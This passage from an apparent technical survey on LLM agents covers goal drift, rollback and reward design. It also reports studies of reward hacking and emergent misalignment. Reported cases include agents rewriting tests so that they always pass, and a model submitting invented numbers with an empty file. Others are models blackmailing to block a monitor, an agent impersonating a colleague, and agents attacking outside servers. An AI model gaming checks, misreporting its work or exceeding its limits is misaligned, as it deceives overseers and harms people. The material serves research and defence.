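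The judge's labels agreed well with human labels on 40 runs, with a kappa of 0.84, compared with 0.61 between the human annotators. But 40 runs spread over seven categories give little information about the rarer ones. Wrong decisions were also the most common fault in the 95-run study, but the second most common there, invented facts, has no category of its own among these seven.

### Goal drift and lost instructions

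Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given, although nobody has changed that goal. Replanning changes the steps but keeps the goal. In the invoice repair, after forty actions on a failing test, an agent may begin to treat passing the test as the goal. It could then edit the test, and every recent action would look like progress. Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded drift from a stated goal, plan or policy in 36 of their 95 runs.

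The growing context probably contributes to failures in long runs, since after forty actions the original request is a few lines among pages of test output. Models sometimes fail to use relevant information in the middle of a long prompt.

Harnesses commonly shorten the context by replacing old text with a summary, which can remove the instruction altogether. "Fix the tax, but don't change invoices already sent" might become "fix the tax". A summary can also turn "refunds not checked" into "refunds verified", which leaves the agent no reason to check them. Later summaries usually build on earlier ones, so the agent may never recover what one of them dropped. If each summary had a 5% chance of dropping a constraint, about 40% of runs with ten summaries would lose it.

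The simplest protection is for the harness to keep the request and its constraints word for word, outside the text it summarises. Wang, Wen and colleagues also recommend storing each fact with its source, the time it was observed and any uncertainty. A shorter context need not make an agent less successful. They cite ACON, a method that uses failed runs to revise its instructions for summarising, which reduced peak context length by 26% to 54% while improving success on three benchmarks.

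Keeping the text doesn't ensure that the agent will use it. In those 41 runs where no agent mentioned the contrary evidence, the evidence was still in an agent's input. A separate check has to compare the evidence with the work, rather than relying on the agent to notice it.

### Checks that could reach each failure

Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate the value of such checks with a simple model. An agent makes a hidden error on 3% of steps, and at each later step an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ruining the task. If the agent never recovers, its chance of getting through 100 steps is about 10%. If it has a 25% chance at each step of correcting an existing error, its chance of getting through rises to about 60%. The rates are invented, but they show how much an agent can gain from catching its errors, even if it makes just as many.

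The right check depends on where the error is.

| Failure | Check that could reach it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works on the wrong task or drifts from the right one | Acceptance criteria that the agent can't edit | Mistakes in the criteria |
| The agent reports something it never verified | Independent review of the original evidence | Errors the reviewer shares |
| The agent acts on an outdated or misread observation | Re-reading the environment before acting | Facts that it can't observe |
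| The plan doesn't fit what the agent has found | Replanning after correcting the belief | Beliefs that nobody has questioned |
| The agent damages files that the harness controls | Rollback to a saved copy | Faults in the plan itself |
| The agent changes an outside system | Compensation, such as issuing a refund | Effects that nothing can reverse |

For each of the 95 runs, Claude also judged which controls could have detected the error and reached the affected part of the system. Task criteria fixed at the start met both conditions in 67% of runs. In ten CaptainAgent runs, for instance, the manager gave its team a garbled or different question, and comparing it with the user's request could have caught the error. For the invoices, the criteria could be tests on three orders whose correct totals someone has calculated by hand. The agent may run these tests but not change them.

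Independent review qualified most often, in 74% of runs. Nobody reran the tasks with a reviewer, so this figure estimates how many errors a reviewer could have seen, not how many it would have caught. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a test in which the best of six frontier models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of 2,518 annotated runs. A reviewer doesn't always need to find the first mistake, but it needs its own evidence. If it reads only the repair agent's summary, it will probably accept "refunds verified" as well.

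Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all rely on one source. In a study of payment approvals that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite, counting independent sources was as safe as the best rule for counting reviewers' votes and blocked fewer correct payments (0.9% versus 7.4%).

Re-reading the environment qualified in 43% of runs. For example, an agent about to send an invoice can query the stored total again instead of relying on a figure from thirty actions ago. This is particularly useful for errors that produce no error message. In an experiment the same paper cites, agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

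Replanning works only if it changes the belief that caused the trouble. If the agent wrongly thinks the billing module calculates the tax, a new plan may search the same module in a different order. Before asking for a plan, the harness could state which belief failed and the evidence against it, such as "Editing the billing module did not change the invoice total." The harness could then remove the transcript of failed edits, which might otherwise lead to further mistakes.

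### The limits of rollback and compensation

Rollback restores a saved copy of the agent's context, its files, or both. Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would start again with the same problem.

The invoice plan might call for removing tax from the discount routine, which refunds also use. Restoring the files after the edit undoes the damage to refunds, but the edit is still in the plan. Returning to a point before the plan existed may not help either, because the model has the same request and information, though it could write a different plan by chance since its output is sampled. Wang, Wen and colleagues did not rerun any of the tasks, so the figures of 35 and 56 are judgements about what would have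 happened. Rollback also requires a way to detect the fault and decide how far back to go.

An agent's effects outside its own context are harder to undo. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's context would not change the account name back or unsend the message.

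Rolling an agent back could even make matters worse. If the harness restores an agent to a point before it paid a refund, the agent has no memory of the payment and may pay again. The same can happen without a rollback when the payment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. In one benchmark that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

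Payment systems usually prevent duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognize and ignore a second copy of the same request. In another cited benchmark, putting a key on every write lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. But a language model generates its request anew each time, and a key computed from the text will change if the wording does. The harness should therefore assign one key to each intended payment and store it where a rollback can't erase it. If the outcome is unknown, the harness should check with the payment service whether the payment went through before trying again.

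Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one. For the chat agent, this would mean restoring the account's name and writing to the colleague who received the wrong message. But compensation can fail, and it can't make a customer forget a private detail in a misdirected email. When an effect can be delayed, the harness can avoid the need for compensation, for example by holding the emails in an outbox until the tests pass and a reviewer has checked the recipients.

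## Whether the reward measures the task

Even if a check catches a finished agent's mistakes, an agent trained with that check as its reward can learn to pass it without doing the task. If the invoice agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the tests pass, it can get that reward by fixing the tax calculation or by changing the tests, and training reinforces whichever approach works.

Let r*(x, y) be how well output y does what the designer wants on task x, and let r̃(x, y) be the score the trainer computes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward as misspecified if r̃ ranks some outputs in a different order from r*. By that standard, nearly every usable reward is misspecified. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the model towards outputs that r̃ overrates.

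### How each kind of reward goes wrong

A final test can miss defects. Suppose two of the eight attempts at the invoice repair pass. One corrects the tax, and the other recognises the orders in the test suite and returns their expected totals. GRPO gives both an advantage of +1.73. If the second method is easier to repeat, it will appear more often in later batches, and the measured success rate will rise while the program stays broken.

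Step scores depend on a judge that makes mistakes. If a judge gives 0.1 for each step it considers useful and wrongly approves 40% of pointless steps, thirty pointless steps earn 1.2 on average, more than the reward of 1 for a successful repair. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, warn that models may severely hack step-level reward models during reinforcement learning.

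When the reward penalizes length or cost, an agent can sometimes score best by giving up. Suppose success earns 1, each action subtracts 0.01, and the repair takes sixty actions. An agent that succeeds with probability p has an expected reward of p − 0.6 if it tries and almost 0 if it stops at once, so it should stop if p is below 60%. A model that succeeds 20% of the time early in training would learn to abandon the task before it became good at it.

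In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on text versions of small grid worlds. In one grid world, the agent loses a point for every step and has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. They apparently mistook it for the goal, and training didn't correct the mistake because drowning quickly lost fewer points than a long, unsuccessful search. A model with 14 billion parameters learned to reach the goal in one run, but the result wasn't stable across random seeds.

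### A loop that pays better than the repair

Rewards for subgoals are meant to help when successful runs are rare. Suppose the trainer gives a reward of 0.2 each time the agent declares a subgoal finished and 1 if the repair succeeds. A run that completes three subgoals, declares each one finished once, and has a 50% chance of success has an expected reward of 3 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.1. A run that declares the same subgoal finished eight times receives 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 without repairing anything. A bonus for every subagent an orchestrator launches would similarly encourage it to launch subagents repeatedly just to collect the bonus.

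Boat Race, another of the grid worlds, contains a loop of this kind. The agent should complete laps of a track, but its reward comes from crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. After training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stepped on and off a single arrow, earning about 22 points while their hidden score for completing laps ended near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no training on the task, mostly drove proper laps and had a hidden score of 48.4. It earned only 24.1 points of visible reward, so that reward barely distinguished the two behaviors.

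Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add intermediate rewards without creating such loops. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that estimates how promising each state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the trainer adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. Over a run of T steps, the added terms cancel in pairs:

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

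If the potential is 0 whenever a run ends, shaping adds the same total, −Φ(s_0), to the reward of every run that starts from s_0, so it can't change which policy is best.

For the invoices, let Φ be 0.2 times the number of different subgoals completed, with γ = 1. Completing a subgoal for the first time adds 0.2. Declaring it finished again adds nothing, because the state hasn't changed. Deleting the failing test and rewriting it subtracts 0.2 and then adds 0.2. When the run ends, the potential drops to 0, which subtracts all the subgoal reward the agent has accumulated. The table gives the expected total reward for four ways of behaving, including a direct repair that skips the subgoals.

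| Behaviour | 0.2 per declaration | 0.2 once per subgoal | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes three subgoals, then a 50% chance of success | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Declares one subgoal eight times, no repair | 1.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Completes three subgoals, then stops | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Skips the subgoals, 55% chance of success | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Rewarding each subgoal only once stops the loop, but an agent that never attempts the repair still scores higher than the one that succeeds most often. Potential-based shaping ranks all four agents by their chance of success.

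The final deduction is easy to forget. If the trainer leaves the potential at 0.6 when a run reaches its step limit, an agent can complete three subgoals, wait, and keep the 0.6.

Shaping also has no effect on GRPO. All the runs in a group start from the same state, so with γ = 1 shaping adds the same constant to each total reward, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. A group of eight failures still gives the model no learning signal. Shaping can speed up methods that use rewards at individual steps, such as PPO with λ below 1, because it gives an immediate signal to a critic that hasn't yet learned the value of a failing test.

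Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of policies, including its mistakes. If the final test accepts a patch that detects the test orders, that patch still scores as well as a correct one. In Boat Race, replacing the arrow rewards with a potential would mean the boat earns nothing by going back and forth, but it would also earn nothing for a completed lap, which returns it to its starting point. The designer would have to reward laps directly. The result also doesn't cover penalties that depend on the agent's choices. HiPER's penalty for keeping a subgoal isn't a difference in potential, so it can change which policy scores best.

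### How often agents take shortcuts

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, ICML 2026) tests whether agents take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The four families of tasks are data pipelines, searches through server logs, speeding up programs, and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps. In independent tasks the agent does one step, and in chained tasks it does up to seven in order, with later steps depending on the results of earlier ones. The agent has a command line, Python and fifteen minutes per task.

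A program outside the agent's sandbox recomputes the right answers. Separately, fixed rules search the logs for six kinds of exploit, such as reading the grader's files, altering the measurement, or inventing the output of a skipped step. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a model. Instead, it read the submission checker, found that the checker only looked for three numbers and a model file, and submitted plausible numbers with an empty file. A run can count as both correct and exploitative, for example if the agent copies correct answers from a file it wasn't meant to use.

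The table gives the results as percentages. The hard variants have more data, more decoys and tighter limits, but offer the same shortcuts.

| Model | Success | Exploits, standard | Exploits, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
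| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 84.8 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The average exploit rate doubled from 4.6% on standard tasks to 9.2% on hard ones. Agents that succeeded without exploits took a median of 12 tool calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones. Thaman concludes that agents turn to shortcuts when honest work takes much longer than the exploit. The exploit rate rose for all thirteen models, though the increases from zero for the two Claude 4.5 models aren't individually significant.

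*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with less hacking on difficult LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval set, and suggests that the harder problems were also harder to cheat on. The two results are compatible if hacking depends on how much harder the honest solution is than the shortcut.

Exploits were rare in chained tasks of one or two steps, increased moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The average at five steps was 8.1%, but that represents only about five exploits among 65 chains, because each model attempted just five chains of each length. The fifth step is also the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so agents may have cheated more because they could no longer check their own work, rather than because the chain was longer. The levelling-off after five steps fits that explanation. A designer could test it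 by putting a step with hidden grading at the start of some chains.

The rules that flag exploits may have missed some. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no exploits, but with a sample that small, up to about 6% of unflagged runs could still contain them, which would more than double the measured average exploit rate. All thirteen models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Whether reward training causes it

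DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training. V3 then learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero skipped that stage and learned from rewards. V3 exploited the task in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Thaman reports gaps of 11.7 to 15.1 percentage points in all four families.

The overall gap is too large to be chance, but the family figures need an explanation. The confidence intervals imply about 275 observations per model, or roughly 69 per family, so one exploit would give a family a rate of about 1.4%. V3's reported family rates of 0.4% to 0.8% are lower than that, so they can't come from simply counting exploits in the sample described.

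Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models differ in all of their later training. R1-Zero had more reward training, but it also wasn't trained on the examples of good behaviour that V3 learned from. Either difference could explain the gap. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of V3, one on rewards it can exploit and the other on rewards it can't.

Thaman also points out that among each company's models, those trained mostly by rewards for reasoning had higher exploit rates than the others. But the Claude 4.5 models, which had low exploit rates, also had reward training as part of a broader process. The difference may therefore come more from what the rewards measured and what other training the models received than from reward training in general.

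In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. They trained each model both with and without the ability to rewrite the function that runs the tests. The prompt did not include an instruction to rewrite it. At the end of training, all the models were given the ability to rewrite the function. Phi-4-mini did so in 99.9% of cases if it had trained with that ability and in 2.5% if it had not. For Llama, the figures were 78.9% and 1.9%. Since each pair started from the same model and used the same training method, the opportunity to earn rewards by rewriting the function caused the difference.

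This behavior seems to have developed in stages. In roughly the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their solutions still failed the new tests. They then tried to solve the problems without changing the tests, with little success. After about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, this time replacing the checks with statements that always pass.

The models appear to have returned to cheating because they rarely earned rewards for honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, although Llama still went back to cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. *Countdown-Code* likewise finds that cheating starts when the true reward levels off or falls.

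Long tasks make this problem worse because an agent early in training rarely completes them. At a 1% success rate, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one genuine success. If a shortcut works in 5% of attempts, about 34% of groups contain at least one successful shortcut, so GRPO will usually encounter the shortcut first.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a model that has learned a rule against cheating can resist training that rewards it. They first taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included "Never Game an Evaluation". They then trained both this model and the original in coding environments that rewarded hacking. On coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, the original model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the constitution also learned to hack, and mixing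 in further training on the constitution didn't reduce it. Monitoring models caught a smaller share of these models' hacks than of the original's. On short writing tasks unlike the training environments, the models with the constitution cheated less than the original, so the earlier training had some lasting effect.

### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on tests changed how models behaved elsewhere. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models in the study that learned to exploit coding environments went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. This spread from narrow training to broad bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. The most reliable protection was an inoculation prompt, an instruction during training that cheating is acceptable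 in that setting.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The prompt included hints about how to cheat, and by the end of training the models cheated in nearly all attempts. They became more misaligned as they learned to cheat. Some used blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed, or falsely accused a colleague. Models trained in a patched environment didn't show the same increase in misalignment, nor did models that cheated under an inoculation prompt. This suggests that what a model learns from cheating depends partly on whether the training presents cheating as wrong.

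The researchers also tried using about 56,000 synthetic documents to teach the model in advance that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model agreed with this when asked, even under pressure. But after it learned to cheat, the four runs with this preparation scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five ordinary runs. The model's stated attitude to cheating therefore poorly predicted how training would change its behaviour.

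Other replications are less clear. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, used the open models Olmo-3 and gpt-oss, which learned to hack consistently but had low rates of misalignment. The inoculation prompt had no measurable benefit, although the error bars were too wide to support a firm conclusion. Judging by its title, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a more negative result. In contrast, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a replication in open models where training with a language-model grader caused more misalignment than imitation on the same number of samples.

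Anthropic's study also gave the model synthetic documents before reward training, and the effect may require them. Jose and Stastny's ordinary runs are evidence against this because they used no such documents, though their prompts included hints about cheating. The effect occurs in some settings, but nobody has established which features of the model or the training determine its size.

### Cheating in evaluations and real incidents

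Cheating can also make an agent's ability impossible to measure. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. Only the lowest estimate is below METR's 16-hour limit for reliable estimates.

None of the three figures cleanly measures what the model could do without cheating. A model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly without it, so scoring the run as a failure can underestimate the model's ability. Rerunning the affected tasks after removing the shortcut from the environment would be more informative than choosing between the scoring rules.

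In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that month that its agents were probably responsible. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Khursheed and colleagues note that the agents had recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. They also mention a Claude model that kept attacking real targets after arguing that the targets were simulated.

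These accounts show that agents broke limits they had recognised, and that at least the OpenAI agents were interested in the scorer, but not that reward training caused this behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues say only that rewards for breaking rules could be one factor. The evaluation also gave the agents a score to pursue, the environment failed to contain them, and agents that could communicate may have influenced one another.

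A developer could test whether reward training causes rule-breaking by running versions of the model from before and after that training in the same sealed simulation. If only the later version broke the rules, reward training would be a likely cause, but greater skill could also explain it. Comparing two equally capable models, one trained with exploitable rewards and one without, would control for skill.

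### What the remedies achieve

The most effective remedy in Wu and Tang's experiments was to stop the model from editing the tests during training. The table compares this with other remedies. "Hacks" is the percentage of attempts after training in which the model rewrote the tests when it could, and "solves" is the percentage of new LeetCode problems it solved when the tests were protected.

| Training | Phi-4-mini hacks | Phi-4-mini solves | Llama hacks | Llama solves |
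|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable tests, no remedy | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Editable tests, shortcut signal suppressed | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Editable tests, penalty from a judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Editable tests, shortcut signal lowers the reward | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Protected tests | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

Making the tests impossible to edit reduced cheating and improved honest performance, because the models then trained on solving the problems. Hiding the tests wasn't enough, since the prompt didn't show them in any condition.

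The shortcut signal comes from inside the model. Wu and Tang compared its internal activity on pairs of sentences that did or didn't describe taking a shortcut, and used the average difference to score each coding attempt. The more successful remedy multiplies an attempt's reward by

1 − α·σ(z)

if its score is above the group average, where z is the standardised score, σ is the sigmoid function and α is 2. They describe this as a discount, but σ(z) is above one half for every positive z, so the multiplier is always negative. An attempt with z = 1 and a reward of 3.5 ends up with −1.6. The formula therefore also punishes honest solutions that happen to have above-average scores. Yet where the tests were protected and there was no cheating to remove, it lowered Phi-4-mini's success rate by only 0.2 points. That is surprisingly little, and other groups should replicate it before relying on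 the method.

Thaman tested how changing the environment affects models that have already been trained. Four changes together reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference well within chance. Individually, stricter boundaries around the grader lowered the exploit rate to 3.8%, restricting file access to 4.1%, verifying each step to 4.4%, and randomising intermediate outputs to 5.2%. The combined rate of 0.8% is below the 1.3% expected if each change removed the same share of the remaining exploits as it did alone, so the changes seem to address mostly different shortcuts.

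The 6.5% starting rate is higher than the 4.6% average of the models' standard scores, so the hardening test may have used a different mix of tasks. The reduction doesn't show that the agents became less willing to cheat, since an agent can't read a file that has been removed. That willingness hardly matters to someone who only needs the agent to do honest work in that environment, but it matters more if the agent will later work somewhere with other weaknesses.

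Hidden tests prevent a fabricated result from earning credit, but they may not stop an agent from trying to cheat. Thaman's exploit rates rose sharply at the first step with hidden grading. During training, a failed attempt to cheat earns nothing, which should discourage it over time. A finished agent doesn't learn from the failure, and the attempt can still cause damage. A hidden suite also leaves some cases untested. For the invoices, it should generate new orders for each run, including refunds and orders with several discounts, so that the agent can't succeed by recognising particular cases.

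Using several graders helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two graders accepts 10% of bad patches and rejects 5% of good ones, and the trainer requires both to approve. If their errors are independent, they accept only 1% of bad patches but reject 9.75% of good ones. If they make the same mistakes, they still accept 10% of bad patches. Training increases the share of bad patches accepted over time because it reinforces any patch that both graders accept, even if such patches were rare at the start.

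In Wu and Tang's experiment, the judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, was effectively an additional grader. It checked attempts for signs of exploiting the tests, and the trainer penalised those it flagged. This cut Phi-4-mini's hacking by about two thirds. When the tests were protected, the judge barely changed the success rate, which was 15.0% with it and 15.2% without. But Phi-4-mini still cheated in nearly a third of attempts when the tests were unprotected, so a judge is a poor substitute for protecting them.

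A rubric breaks the reward into written criteria, which can cover things that tests miss, such as whether the report describes the fault correctly. But adding up the scores can hide an essential failure. If ten criteria are worth 0.1 each, a patch that calculates the wrong tax can still earn 0.9 by meeting the other nine, such as being tidy, documented and fast. The designer can avoid this by giving no reward unless the tax is correct, but this makes rewards rarer again. Wang and colleagues' survey lists rubric grading among the settings where models learn to manipulate the judge, so a written criterion is only as reliable as the judge that applies it.

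## When delegating to subagents beats one agent

An orchestrator could send one subagent to search the billing module, another to read the discount code and a third to check the refunds. If the tests then pass, a reward of 1 shows that the repair worked but not that splitting up the task helped, since a single agent might have made the same repair with less compute. The reward used to train an orchestrator therefore has to encourage it to try delegating without making delegation a goal in itself.

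### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. According to Moonshot's report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model can use tools itself or create subagents and give them work.

Moonshot updates only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed checkpoints (saved copies of a model), from small models at first and larger ones later. The trainer treats their reports like search results, as text that the orchestrator reads but didn't write. Moonshot froze the subagents because of the credit assignment problem, since some subagents can fail even when the final answer is correct, or succeed when it's wrong. Freezing them also avoids a difficulty in training a planner and an executor together, which is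 that the executor keeps changing while the planner learns to use it. The drawback is that the subagents can't improve at the work they receive.

The reward for a run is

r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf.

The last term, r_perf, scores the result. The first, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself. On its own, this bonus would lead to the opposite fault, spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator launches many subagents without dividing the task sensibly. The middle term, r_finish, counters this by rewarding the share of subtasks that the subagents complete.

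An orchestrator could still earn both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks that any subagent would finish. Moonshot therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the result. This removes the incentive for pointless delegation, but an orchestrator that learned to do it earlier in training may continue.

The trainer calculates advantages as GRPO does, so good and bad decisions to delegate in the same run get equal credit, but it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The training tasks involve searching many sources, reading long documents or downloading many files. A single agent would struggle to finish these tasks within the step limit, and the prompts never tell the orchestrator to delegate.

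### Critical steps

Moonshot measures the length of a run by its critical steps, the steps on the slowest path through the work. A run consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool or launches a group of subagents that work at the same time. The total is

critical steps = Σ_t (S_main,t + max_i S_sub,i,t),

where S_main,t is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i,t is the number subagent i takes.

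Suppose the invoice orchestrator reads the bug report, launches four subagents that take 6, 7, 8 and 15 steps, and then writes its conclusion. The run has 1 + (1 + 15) + 1 = 18 critical steps and 39 steps in total. If the orchestrator splits the longest subtask into parts of 7 and 8 steps, the critical steps fall to 11 and the total stays at 39. Adding ten useless subagents of eight steps each would raise the total to 119 but leave the critical steps at 11. The measure rewards dividing the work evenly, but it doesn't discourage useless work done in parallel.

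Moonshot limits critical steps rather than total steps in both training and evaluation. That suits a user who is waiting for an answer. It also lets a group of subagents do several times as much work as a single agent under the same limit.

### What the swarm gained

Moonshot calls the orchestrator and its subagents an agent swarm. The table gives Moonshot's scores for the same model working alone and as a swarm. BrowseComp consists of research questions that need many searches, and WideSearch tasks require compiling large tables of facts. Moonshot's in-house test includes reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words.

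| Test | One agent | One agent that clears its context | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| In-house test | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

*Kimi K2.5* emphasises the swarm's 17.8-point gain over a single agent on BrowseComp. But a single agent achieves most of that gain if its harness discards old history when the context overflows, and the swarm beats it by only 3.5 points. Much of the swarm's advantage therefore seems to come from keeping contexts short, which doesn't require subagents. The other two tests lack this comparison, and Moonshot designed the in-house one to reward parallel work.

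The swarm also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent, with the larger speedups at higher scores. The Kimi website gives the same range as a reduction in critical steps, which isn't the same as a reduction in time because one step can take much longer than another.

Moonshot's description of the reward omits the values of λ₁ and λ₂ and the schedule on which they fade. The swarm results don't include a version trained without one of the bonuses or a count of the tokens used, so it is unclear whether the bonuses were necessary or how much computation the extra accuracy required. A later version, K2.6, can run up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps, up from 100 and 1,500, but Zhang treats these as company figures that nobody has independently reproduced.

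### Credit for each decision to delegate

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also trains only the orchestrator, but it estimates the value of the orchestrator's separate decisions. The orchestrator first sets a milestone, such as finding where the program adds the second tax. It then plans the subtasks, notes which depend on others, and assigns each to an executor from a list of executors with their abilities, costs and tools. Independent subtasks run at the same time. The orchestrator reads the combined result and either sets another milestone or answers.

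To train the orchestrator, the researchers pick random decisions from several complete runs. For each one, they go back to the history just before it, have the orchestrator decide again, and continue the run to the end. When they resample a milestone, they also resample its plan, but when they resample only a plan, they keep its milestone. Doing this for every action of an ordinary agent would take far too much compute, but an orchestrator makes far fewer decisions.

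Each decision gets three rewards. For performance, suppose k of the n runs that continue from a decision succeed. The reward is the probability that ψ₁ is greater than ψ₀, where

ψ₁ ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) and ψ₀ ~ Beta(1, n + 1).

The first distribution is an estimate of the decision's true success rate given k successes in n runs, and the second is the same estimate for a decision with no successes. A decision that succeeds once in one run gets 0.83, and one that never succeeds gets 0.5. With eight runs, four successes give 0.985 and eight give 0.99998. The formula separates decisions that sometimes work from those that never do, but it hardly distinguishes a reliable decision from one that works half the time.

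The second reward compares a decision's cost with that of the alternatives from the same history, so an orchestrator loses credit for launching needless subagents. This reward can also favour a decision that fails at low cost. The third reward is 1 if the plan is well formed and runs, and 0 otherwise. None of these rewards includes credit for creating subagents.

The trained orchestrator beat the strongest alternative by 0.7 to 3.8 points on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, household tasks and research. It scored 1.16 to 1.59 times as high on a measure that also accounts for cost. Liu and colleagues report that it could also use executors it wasn't trained with.

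A group of agents can learn to coordinate without an orchestrator. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), three small specialised models bid for each turn. The highest bidder acts, then passes a share of the later reward, equal to its bid, to the agent that acted before it. On new Minecraft worlds, the three averaged a reward of 41.5, compared with 20.3 for one model trained with the same amount of computation. When the specialists took turns instead of bidding, they reached only about 15 in training, below the single model's roughly 20, so specialisation was not enough without a good way to choose who acts. The group had three separate sets of weights, so the comparison matched computation but not total model size.

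### 260 configurations with matched compute

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, asked when several agents do better than one if they have no more computation to spend. They gave every system the same tools, task prompts and computing budget, and tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four arrangements of several:

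- Independent agents work separately, and the system combines their answers.
- Centralised agents report to an orchestrator.
- Decentralised agents exchange messages with each other.
- Hybrid systems have an orchestrator and also let agents talk to each other.

Centralised agents did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where the work divides into separate parts. Decentralised agents did 9.2% better at browsing the web. On PlanCraft, a planning task in which each step constrains the next, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent, and independent agents did worst. These percentages are relative to the single agent's score, so if it scores 40%, a gain of 80.8% raises that to 72.3% and a loss of 70% lowers it to 12%.

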